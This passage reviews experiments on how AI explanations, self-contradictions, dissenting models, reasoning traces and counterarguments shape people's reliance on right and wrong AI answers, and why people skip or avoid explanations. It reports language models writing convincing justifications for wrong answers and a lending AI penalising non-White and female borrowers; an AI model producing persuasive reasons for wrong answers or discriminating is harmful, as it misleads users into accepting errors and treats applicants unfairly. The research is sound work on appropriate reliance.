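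The two effects can work against each other. Suppose a well-written paragraph cuts the officer's check to two minutes but also leads her to believe that the AI is wrong only once in 50 applications. She now expects a check to save her about one minute on average, which is less than it takes, so she has no reason to do it, although the AI is as unreliable as before. Making an explanation easier to read may therefore also make people less inclined to check the answer. The result depends on whether they still doubt the answer enough to do the quicker check.

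### Checking the reasons and checking the answer

The reasons in an explanation can be easy to verify without helping people verify the answer, and true reasons can make a wrong answer look well supported. Anchor's rules are one example, since participants could confirm every fact in them. In the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues, people could compare the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but confirming that a dish contained avocado didn't tell them whether fat exceeded the stated share. This may be why, when the AI was wrong, they did worse with these lists than with pictures of similar meals.

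In some tasks, users can't verify the answer when they have to decide. The records that they and the AI see don't include a student's result or a defendant's future behaviour, and an explanation can only rearrange those records or argue from them. Telling people how uncertain the AI is may help more with such decisions. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues tested this in 2024 with many of the same cases, and found that uncertainty information improved decisions compared with predictions alone. A language model can defend right and wrong answers equally well, but uncertainty can differ between answers that are likely to be right and those likely to be wrong.

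A person's ability to verify an answer also depends on what they know. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

The best predictor of whether an explanation helps or harms is therefore whether it lets the user verify the answer without more effort than she is willing to make. This fits the results of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations helped when checking was easy, and those from MIT Solve, where compliance rose when GPT-4 gave opinions that screeners could not check. The MIT Solve evidence is weaker because its objective and subjective criteria also differed in other ways, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied the effort of checking. Generic explanations have difficulty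 meeting this condition because they have to suit users who can check different things. The bank's chart would come closer to meeting it if it printed the income that the AI had used. The applicant could then compare the figure with his latest payslip and see that it was out of date. But if the figure was correct and the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it, the chart would still not help him detect the error.

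## Experiments with explanations that contradict the AI's answer

Most of the explanations in the decision experiments supported the AI's answer, which may be why they rarely helped people reject a wrong one. An explanation that contradicts the answer could alert people to an error, but it could also discourage them from accepting correct answers.

Such a conflict can arise in different ways. Suppose the bank's AI rightly recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who has missed several payments. A faulty explanation might show a long bar for "months at current address", which the AI hardly used. The loan officer may then overrule a good recommendation because the reason shown is poor. A self-contradicting explanation might state that the repayments would take more than half of the applicant's income, then give figures showing that they would take a fifth. A dissenting explanation deliberately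 argues the other side, for example by making the case for approving the loan. In each example, the conflict is within what the AI shows and doesn't depend on what the officer had first decided.

A faulty explanation of a right answer can make the answer seem wrong. When the AI contradicts itself, that may be a valid warning of an error, if it does so mostly when its answer is wrong. A dissenting explanation can appear beside right and wrong answers alike, so the officer can't tell from its presence whether the answer is right and has to judge how good the argument is.

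### Faulty explanations

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested faulty explanations in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, using a tool much like the one in their later kitchen study. They gave 160 online workers 20 yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" One group had only the videos. The other three also saw the tool's answers, 16 of which were right. One of these three groups saw no explanations, another saw the tool's real explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video, and the third saw explanations that the researchers had taken from other questions. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question.

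People who saw the real explanations made significantly fewer errors than every other group. People who saw faulty explanations made significantly more errors than those who saw only the AI's answers, and also more than those who had no AI. The faulty-explanation group also agreed with the AI significantly less often than the answers-only group, which agreed about 80% of the time.

These overall results are enough to show that faulty explanations made people reject right answers. Let r be the share of right answers people accept and w the share of wrong ones. With an AI that is right 80% of the time,

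agreement = 0.8r + 0.2w

accuracy = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − w)

agreement + accuracy = 1.6r + 0.2

Agreement and accuracy both fell, so people must have accepted a smaller share of the AI's right answers. If agreement fell further than accuracy, they also caught more of its wrong answers, but too few to make up for the additional right answers they rejected.

Nourani and colleagues think that people who saw faulty explanations lost trust in the tool and overruled it hastily, since they also answered faster than people who saw no explanations. But the faulty explanations may have sent people to the wrong part of the video. Someone who looks there for an orange and doesn't find one will answer "no", even if she trusts the tool completely. This reading fits the finding that people with faulty explanations did not rate the tool's accuracy significantly lower than the others did, although seeing the correct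 answers could also have kept their estimates realistic.

The bogus explanations of Eurovision songs in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues had no such effect, perhaps because few people noticed anything wrong with them. A faulty explanation is probably most likely to lead people away from a right answer when they can see the fault or when they act on the explanation.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

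Language models sometimes write explanations whose statements can't all be true. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched how 16 people dealt with such explanations while thinking aloud. Each participant used ChatGPT to answer a general question, a legal or health question and a mathematical one. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and in 9 of these the participant gave the same wrong answer in the end.

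Participants took contradictions as a sign that something was wrong. In one session, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and found the right answer.

The participants then repeated their tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, one of which asked ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Because participants chose which prompts to use, the study didn't isolate the effect of that one. Still, users may not ask for the opposing case when they can, or change their minds when they get it.

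The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, with the design and analysis plan recorded in advance. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" An AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, was right on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The workflow was one-step, so "accepted" in the table includes people who would have chosen the same answer anyway.

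| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is the effect explanations are meant to have. People answered about 53% of the questions correctly with links alone, compared with 45% when they saw only Theta's answer.

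The pages an AI links to can contradict its answer. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the linked pages. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and some comments show that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That would be a danger with inaccurate or irrelevant links, but the links in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant.

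Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. For example, the one about Brazil answered "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, a significant difference. They accepted about 73% of wrong answers with no explanation, if the rows with and without links are averaged. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the explanations' persuasive effect without making people much more sceptical than they would have been with no explanation.

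Seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, which is still a large share. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, because the texts were short and needed no special knowledge.

The experiment can't show whether contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because none of the 12 explanations for right answers contained any. People might also have rejected right answers if the explanations had contradicted themselves. The contradictory explanations also belonged to different questions from most of the consistent ones, and the questions with contradictions may have been easier. The researchers obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A model asked to justify a wrong answer may contradict itself more often than one that gives a wrong answer on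 its own, though Kim and colleagues report that simply asking the question produced similar texts.

These contradictions gave people a reason to doubt the AI's answer and also a way to work out the correct one, by comparing the two population figures. If an explanation only gave two different dates, with no sign of which was right, a reader would know that something was wrong but not what to answer instead.

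### A second model that disagrees

An AI's explanation won't always contradict its answer when the answer is wrong. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, proposed deliberately giving users an explanation that does. They compare the user to a judge, who should hear both sides before ruling. Their method uses two models, f and g, trained on the same data. When the models disagree on a case x, so that f(x) ≠ g(x), the explanation of g's answer is a dissenting explanation for f's answer.

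One experiment tested explanations that contradict the AI's answer, using genuine and fake hotel reviews and 178 people in four groups. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and saw the main model's verdict on each, which was right for 12 and wrong for 8. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw highlights, chosen by LIME, on the words that supported it. The dissent group saw these highlights, then a note that another model predicted the opposite, followed by a second copy of the review with that model's supporting words highlighted. The last group saw the main model's evidence for and against its verdict in two colours.

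People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted significantly fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only the supporting one. They also accepted significantly fewer than people who saw one model's evidence for and against, so the effect didn't come just from having more to read. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups. The supporting explanation did not make people accept more wrong verdicts than the verdict alone did.

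The results are compatible with dissent making people more doubtful about every verdict, right or wrong. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped in that case, but the drop would have been hard to detect. By the formula for blind acceptance, if people become 10 percentage points less likely to accept any verdict from a model that is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls by only 2 points. A study with about 45 people per group would probably miss a change that small.

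The researchers' later comparison with 45 people who judged the same reviews without AI makes this more likely. These people were right 61% of the time. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts match as often as expected by chance and 1 when they match completely. Agreement with the main model was 0.115 for people who had not seen its verdicts and 0.34 for people who saw them with a supporting explanation. For people who also saw the dissent, agreement was about the same as for people without AI.

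Dissent therefore seems to have removed most of the model's influence. This didn't lower accuracy here, because the model was no better than people on these 20 reviews. On the full set of reviews, the model was right about 87% of the time, and people who relied on their own judgement would do much worse than people who followed it. In their comments, many of those who saw the dissent wrote that they distrusted the AI, and a few that they had chosen whichever copy of the review had more highlighting.

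The experiment also does not show whether the dissenting explanation itself had any effect. People in the dissent group learned that a second model disagreed, which alone might have made them ignore the first. A group that saw only the second model's verdict, without highlights, would have settled this.

### When disagreement is itself a warning

Outside the experiment, the two models disagreed on only about one review in ten. Real disagreement of this kind is limited by how often the models err:

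share of disagreements ≤ error rate of f + error rate of g

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of cases, and they reach 20% only if they are never wrong on the same case. When they disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. If a tool showed dissent only when the models disagreed, users would know which answers need a second look. Participants couldn't use dissent this way because the models disagreed on every review they saw.

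Real disagreement is too rare to supply a counterargument for every answer, so Reingold and colleagues developed ways to produce more of it. One was to train the second model partly to match the truth and partly to contradict the first:

loss = error against the true labels + λ · error against the opposite of f's verdicts

A larger λ rewards contradiction more. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased disagreement from 8.7% to 16.6% of reviews and lowered the second model's accuracy from 89% to 81%. Another method, retraining a model on a single review until it changed its verdict, worked for about 80% of the test reviews and left the model's overall accuracy at around 88%.

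If the system can produce a dissent for almost any case, a dissent is no longer evidence that the case is doubtful, a drawback the researchers don't consider. The user then has to judge the argument itself, which for hotel reviews means deciding which set of highlighted words looks more convincing.

### The case for and against a language model's answer

A language model can write an opposing argument when asked, without a second model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such arguments with the kinds of explanation chatbots usually give. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. They judged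 whether an AI's answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The AI, DeepSeek R1, was right on four of the eight.

The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model generates before it answers. A third saw a short summary of the trace, which resembles what several AI companies show their users. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote after the answer had been generated. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

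| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted answers blindly would score zero. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and one-sided explanations can make it harder for people to detect wrong answers, and that only the two-sided explanation really improved their ability to tell the difference.

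The table supports only part of this. People who saw both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right ones than people who saw the answer alone. But compared with the answer alone, only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers. Full traces left it unchanged, and summaries lowered it slightly. Traces also helped people tell right from wrong answers as much as the two-sided explanation did. Both groups were 60.4% accurate, but people with traces wrongly accepted more answers and wrongly rejected fewer.

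The measure that gives the paper its title leads to a similar result. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was lowest with the two-sided explanation, at 40.9%, compared with 41.9% with traces. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues reasonably attribute this to these participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but the result also means that every kind of explanation reduced false trust in this experiment.

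All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of the two-sided explanation over the answer alone is a difference of about seven judgements, which could easily arise by chance.

Traces may have helped partly because some of them were confusing. People found 43.5% of the traces unhelpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted only 36% of the answers in those cases and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they found the trace helpful. The AI was wrong in most of the cases where people found the trace unhelpful, so a confusing trace may have worked as an unintended warning, like Theta's contradictions. A tidy explanation written afterwards removes that warning. People rated the one-sided case helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation,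 and accepted the most wrong answers with it.

### Better judgement or more doubt

In Palod's experiment, seeing both sides raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points compared with seeing the answer alone, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. An obvious objection to all of these methods is that contradiction makes people doubt everything, but general doubt would have lowered acceptance of right answers too, so it can't explain this result, if the result is real. Compared with seeing only one side, though, seeing both lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong ones by 11.

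The objection is stronger for Reingold's hotel reviews, where people who saw the dissenting explanations behaved much as if they had no AI. It is strongest for the faulty video explanations, which were shown to make people reject correct answers. The contradictions in Kim's study neither confirm nor rule out the objection.

An opposing argument improves people's judgement of an AI's answer only if it is more convincing when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't identify any in the solution. Readers who know some calculus may realise that these are only possibilities, but to others they may sound as serious as a real error. Among participants who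 said they already knew how to solve the problem, those who saw both sides judged 61.5% of answers correctly, compared with 80% of those who saw only the answer. These percentages come from few judgements, but they raise the possibility that a list of hypothetical errors can unsettle people who were right.

Whether counterarguments help also depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose they convince the loan officer 60% of the time when the AI is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right, which would be a good result by the standard of these experiments. If the AI is right on 50 of 100 applications, she rejects 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and makes 70 correct decisions instead of the 50 she would make by accepting every answer. If the AI is right on 90 of 100, she rejects 6 wrong answers and 18 right ones, and makes 78 correct decisions instead of 90.

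The AI was right on only 50% to 60% of the cases in the experiments by Kim, Reingold and Palod, so rejecting its answers lowered people's accuracy less than it would with a better AI. If the acceptance rates in Palod's table also held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with full traces and 66% with the case for and against. These figures are not forecasts, because people would probably accept more answers from such an AI, but they show that the tie between the two formats depends on the AI being wrong half the time.

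If an AI is usually right, showing a counterargument beside every answer is therefore likely to do more harm than showing one only when there is a specific reason for doubt, such as a second model that independently gives a different answer or a figure that conflicts with the answer. None of these experiments compared the two approaches. A direct test would use an AI that is usually right, show one group a counterargument every time and another group only when independent models give different answers, and count how many right answers each group rejects for every wrong one it catches.

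## Whether people read explanations, skip them or avoid them

The decision experiments compared people who had an explanation on the screen with people who didn't, but people don't necessarily read an explanation they are shown. To find out whether they do, researchers can time people's answers, hide an instruction in the text to see who follows it, or make people click to open an explanation. They can also ask people in interviews when they would want one. Each method has a weakness. For example, a long pause may be hesitation rather than reading, and people don't always do what they say they would.

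### Reading times and a hidden instruction

Spillner and colleagues wanted to compare workflows and explanation formats in their student dropout task, but many participants answered too quickly to have read much. The researchers therefore put their original questions aside and explored the data to find out what had happened. Their analysis covers 283 online participants, who each judged up to 15 students in a two-step workflow, with or without explanations, and were not told whether their answers were right.

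Half of the final decisions took less than six seconds, and in 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. When the AI agreed with their first choice, their second decision took 54% as long as when it disagreed.

This difference is weaker evidence of skipping than it seems, because people who see their own answer confirmed have less to think about even when there is no explanation to read. The researchers found no sign in their statistical model that the difference depended on the format of the explanation, or on whether there was one at all. People who had a written explanation took about four times as long as people who had none, and this ratio didn't clearly change when the AI agreed with them, so they were probably reading at least some of the text even then.

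One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that was plainly wrong. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. The researchers at first concluded that almost nobody had taken the study seriously.

But the instruction appeared with only one student, the easiest of the set. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them, so the test can't show how many people would have missed the instruction if the AI had disagreed with them. Following the instruction also meant giving up an answer that both the AI and the student's data supported, so some people may have read it and thought it was a website error.

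Quick answers were at least as accurate as slow ones. First choices that took under two seconds were right 65.4% of the time, and those that took over 20 seconds were right 64.6%, so people could apparently judge these students at a glance. Among final decisions, the fastest were right 75.1% of the time and the slowest 66.8%.

The slow decisions probably included more cases where the AI had disagreed with people, and those cases were harder, so this result does not show that reading the explanation did harm. People answered faster when the AI agreed with them. The published figures imply that they ended up right in about 55% of the cases where it had disagreed, compared with 72.3% overall.

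### Explanations that changed people's minds

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before seeing the AI's answers to 72.3% afterwards. They would have scored about the same by copying the AI every time, since its answers were right for 11 of the 15 students.

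People spent different amounts of time on the three explanation formats, and some formats persuaded them more than others. The table compares each format with showing no explanation.

| Format | Time over the second decision | Odds ratio for switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting in the data table | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 |
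| Written text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 |

The odds ratios of 4.9 and 6.5 compare the odds of switching, which are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. Spillner and colleagues incorrectly describe them as how many times as likely people were to switch. If 40% of people switch without an explanation, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 6.5 raises them to 4.3, which corresponds to 81% of people switching, about twice as many. The estimates are also very imprecise, with margins of error from 2.0 to 21.7 for written text and from 1.2 to 20.7 for bar charts.

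A more serious problem with comparing the formats is that the researchers tested them in two rounds with different AIs. The groups with highlighting and with no explanation were in the first round, which used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had chosen in advance. The groups with bar charts and text were in the second, which used a real model of about the same accuracy. Both formats with a significant effect were tested in the second round, so the new model could account for part of the difference.

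The figure of 6.5 also applies only to people with no AI experience, a minority of the participants. In this group, people with written explanations switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Text had a much smaller effect on people with AI experience, who switched in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. That gap is no wider than the average for all participants.

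People also switched less often when they had spent longer on their first choice, which fits the concern that people in two-step studies anchor on their first decision.

### When skipping makes sense

A person who skips an explanation may be careless, or may have judged correctly that it isn't worth reading. Agreement is a good reason to think an answer is right. Suppose a person is right with probability h and an AI with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes/no question, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is

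P(right | agree) = hp / (hp + (1 − h)(1 − p))

With the accuracies in the dropout study, 65.5% for people and about 73% for the AI, this comes to 84%. When the two disagree, an explanation might show which of them is wrong. Someone with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the disagreements. The cost-of-checking account predicts the same behaviour, because agreement makes an error seem less likely.

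The weak point is the assumption that the errors are unrelated. The loan officer and the bank's AI use the same file, so if it lists the applicant's old income, both may refuse him for the same mistaken reason. Their agreement then makes the refusal seem better supported than it is. Similarly, if the AI discriminates against a group, an officer with the same prejudice will agree with it and may never look at the reasons.

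Selective reading can also distort what people learn about the system. An officer who opens the chart only when she disagrees with the AI sees its reasons mainly in disputed cases, so she may think its reasoning is worse than it is.

Skipping also makes it harder to interpret experiments in which explanations had no effect. If only people who read an explanation can benefit from it, then

average effect = share who read it × effect on readers

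An explanation that improves readers' accuracy by ten percentage points will raise the group's average by only four points if 40% of the group reads it. Many of the decision experiments were too small to detect a change of that size. Their results still show the effect of displaying an explanation, but they are weaker evidence of how useful it is to someone who reads it. This calculation leaves out any effect on people who merely notice that a reason is given, as with empty explanations.

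Spillner and colleagues are unsure how far their results apply outside the study. They question whether online participants are suitable for this kind of research, although these participants did the task about as well as people in an earlier laboratory session. They also see no easy way to measure attention without changing it, because people who have to wear an eye tracker or answer questions about an explanation know that someone wants them to read it.

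### Surprise as a reason to read

Several researchers have suggested that people mostly want an explanation when an AI surprises them. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues this for devices that people generally trust, such as household robots. According to the paper, someone who asks why the robot did something usually expected it to do something else, so a good explanation should help them find where their reasoning differed from the AI's. The paper cites Liao and colleagues (2020) for the claim that non-experts' requests for explanations usually come from surprise, but Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, so this is evidence of what designers think users want.

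In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants preferred fuller explanations when a robot did something unexpected, because they wanted to find the cause. They also wanted wording that people with any level of education could understand. Participants were comparing explanations as part of a study, so their preferences don't show how much people would read while busy with something else.

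In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 people in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of AI to imagine using it for decisions that mattered to them, such as setting the price of their house or checking their risk of diabetes. Storyboards showed the AI agreeing or disagreeing with the person's view. For each situation, the interviewer asked whether participants would accept the AI's help and whether they would need an explanation from it.

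Some participants saw no need for an explanation when the AI's prediction matched what they expected. Others still wanted one, to feel more confident or to find out how to improve the result. One participant said that once he trusted a diabetes prediction, he would care less about the reasons for it than about how to lower his risk. An explanation of why the AI gave its answer would not tell him how to lower it.

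When the AI disagreed with them, many people wanted reasons so that they could check its prediction. But some who were confident in their own judgement said they would dismiss the AI without looking at its explanation, and others were ready to give up their own view if the AI reported high certainty. People in either group could settle a disagreement without weighing the AI's reasons, although disagreement is when an explanation has the best chance of correcting a mistake.

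The participants also distinguished between explanations of one answer and statements about the whole system. Some thought users should learn the AI's overall accuracy before using it and didn't need to see it every time. This fits the concern that people stop noticing a repeated warning. When a self-driving car slowed down unexpectedly, one participant found its overall performance figures "too general" and wanted to know why it had slowed at that moment.

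All of this is what participants said they would do in an imagined house sale, shown in a storyboard. Each participant also spent about an hour discussing explanations with a researcher, which probably made explanations seem more important than they would in daily life.

### Explanations on a dating site

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of surprise in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026). They built a fictitious dating site and recruited 227 single people in the United States. Participants answered questions about themselves, then read that the site normally finds five "Top Picks" for each user. They then saw two, five or ten. Within each group, some people got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, some a concise one and some none.

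When the site found more or fewer matches than the five it had promised, detailed explanations increased people's trust and their sense that they understood the site. Concise explanations worked better when it found exactly five. People apparently wanted to know more even after the pleasant surprise of extra matches, which the researchers had not expected.

Penn State's own account, *To explain or not?*, differs on this point. It reports that a simple explanation was enough when the site found ten matches, and that people needed a detailed one only when it found two. People who got the promised five reportedly trusted the site without any explanation. In both accounts, people need more explanation after a disappointment than when everything goes as expected. The result for ten matches is less certain, especially because the 227 participants were split into nine groups of only about 25 each.

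Participants in the experiment could ask for more information, but the main results concern their trust and how well they felt they understood the site, rather than whether they read the explanations. The earlier belief studies found that people can feel they understand an AI without predicting it any better. The number of matches also doesn't measure their quality, so a person who trusted the site more after a detailed explanation wasn't necessarily right to do so.

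### Choosing not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because they suspect what is in it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real loans. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on $10,000 loans for two unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants knew that if the researchers randomly picked their response, the lender would follow it.

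In his registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan aimed for 2,500 people, divided into two equal groups. One group received fixed pay, and the other received a bonus if the borrower repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the amounts as 50 cents and a dollar. Most participants could choose whether to see an explanation, and some could also choose whether to see the AI's prediction.

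According to the plan, people who opened an explanation saw one of three fixed versions. The first gave only a vague, system-level account of how such an AI predicts risk. The second added a SHAP analysis of the financial reasons for the high-risk rating, and the third also included the borrower's race and gender in that analysis.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, their rate of avoiding the explanation was about ten percentage points higher than that of the others.

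Chan's results are good evidence that some people skipped the explanations to avoid what they might learn about race and gender, which Chan calls "willful ignorance". The gap between the two pay groups faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial, and nearly vanished when irrelevant details, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, replaced race and gender. If people paid by results had skipped the explanations only because they could already see from the prediction who was likely to repay, the gap should have been similar whatever the explanations were about.

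When people saw that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, they overrode its recommendation more often, by 7.4 percentage points according to Altiorem, although following it was more profitable. This gave people a reason to avoid the explanations. If they left an explanation closed, they could follow the recommendation and keep the better chance of a bonus without knowing whether the AI had discriminated.

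Other people did not accept not knowing as an excuse. Participants could pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision, and they cut more from people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating.

Deliberate avoidance still accounts for only part of the skipping. If 55% of people left the explanation closed and the two pay groups differed by about ten points, roughly half of those with nothing at stake must have left it closed too. Most of them probably weren't interested enough to look. The participants were also online workers who made one decision for a bonus of a dollar or less. A bank employee may have a larger bonus to protect, but may also have to justify a refusal to a manager or regulator, so the amount of avoidance could be quite different at work.

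### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment left out fairness and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. The pricing method gave them nothing to gain by misstating the amount.

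They then learned, at no cost, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because only the explanation could show whether the gap was the reason for the label. If it was, the AI had misjudged the borrower and they could ignore its warning, but if the label had another cause, the warning still applied.

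In a made-up example, a correct prediction pays $1, and the label is equally likely to come from the employment gap or from missed payments. Borrowers like this one repay 80% of the time if the reason is the gap and 20% of the time if it is missed payments. Someone who knows about the certificate but not the reason for the label can only guess, and will be right half the time. With the explanation, she will be right 80% of the time, so it is worth up to 30 cents to her. Before she knew about the certificate, the gap also looked like a bad sign, and she would have predicted a default whichever reason the explanation gave, so it was worth nothing to her.

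In the experiment, people's offers fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. They may have felt they now knew enough about the gap, although they still didn't know whether it had caused the label. Offers rose by 23.7% only when the researchers took people through the reasoning step by step. Chan interprets this as people correcting a mistake once they understand it. Some of the rise could also come from suggestion, because teaching people why an explanation is useful strongly hints that they should offer more.

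The loan officer is often in this position. She may know why an applicant left a job or moved house when the AI has only the dates. People with this kind of knowledge benefit most from seeing which facts the AI used, but if she behaves like Chan's participants, having it will make her less interested in the chart.

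## Differences between users, and tests of tailored explanations

People's prior knowledge can change how interesting they find an explanation, and may also change how it affects their decisions. For example, a chart that helps a loan officer could mislead an applicant. If so, perhaps the bank should give each of them a different chart.

The argument for tailoring explanations combines three claims. There is reasonable evidence that the same explanation affects people differently, a little evidence that fitting it to the person improves their understanding, and almost none that doing so improves their decisions.

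### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested lay people and physicians on skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They had first learned a standard checklist of warning signs, such as an irregular border. For every participant, the AI was right on 10 photographs and wrong on 2. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar photographs or a few written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons after a separate model had made the diagnosis, so it also gave reasons for the wrong diagnoses.

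The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each format in percentage points.

| What came with the AI's answer | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These changes appear to be in percentage points, although Xu and colleagues write them with a percent sign, as does a trade report, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Xu and colleagues also write "6.1%" for the rise from 69.7% to 75.8%, which is 6.1 percentage points. The other figures are also consistent with percentage points. For written reasons, 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 is about 7.7, the overall gain.

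Compared with the answer alone, written reasons increased the gain from right answers by about 56% and the loss from wrong ones by about 45%. They therefore made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and did little to help them tell which it was. The increase in loss was significant (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. Even so, people may have had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Suppose they would have judged 70% of the photographs correctly without help, whether or not the AI was right. They would then have disagreed with 30% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With written reasons, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong.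 Under this assumption, they gave up about 45% of their disagreements with right answers, but only about 30% of their disagreements with wrong ones.

People also struggled to judge the quality of the written reasons. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, poor written reasons raised accuracy by about 12 points more than poor heat maps and 9 points more than poor sets of similar photographs. Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were "vague or generic".

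In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Participants had just learned a checklist that included asymmetry, which probably made the reason easy to accept.

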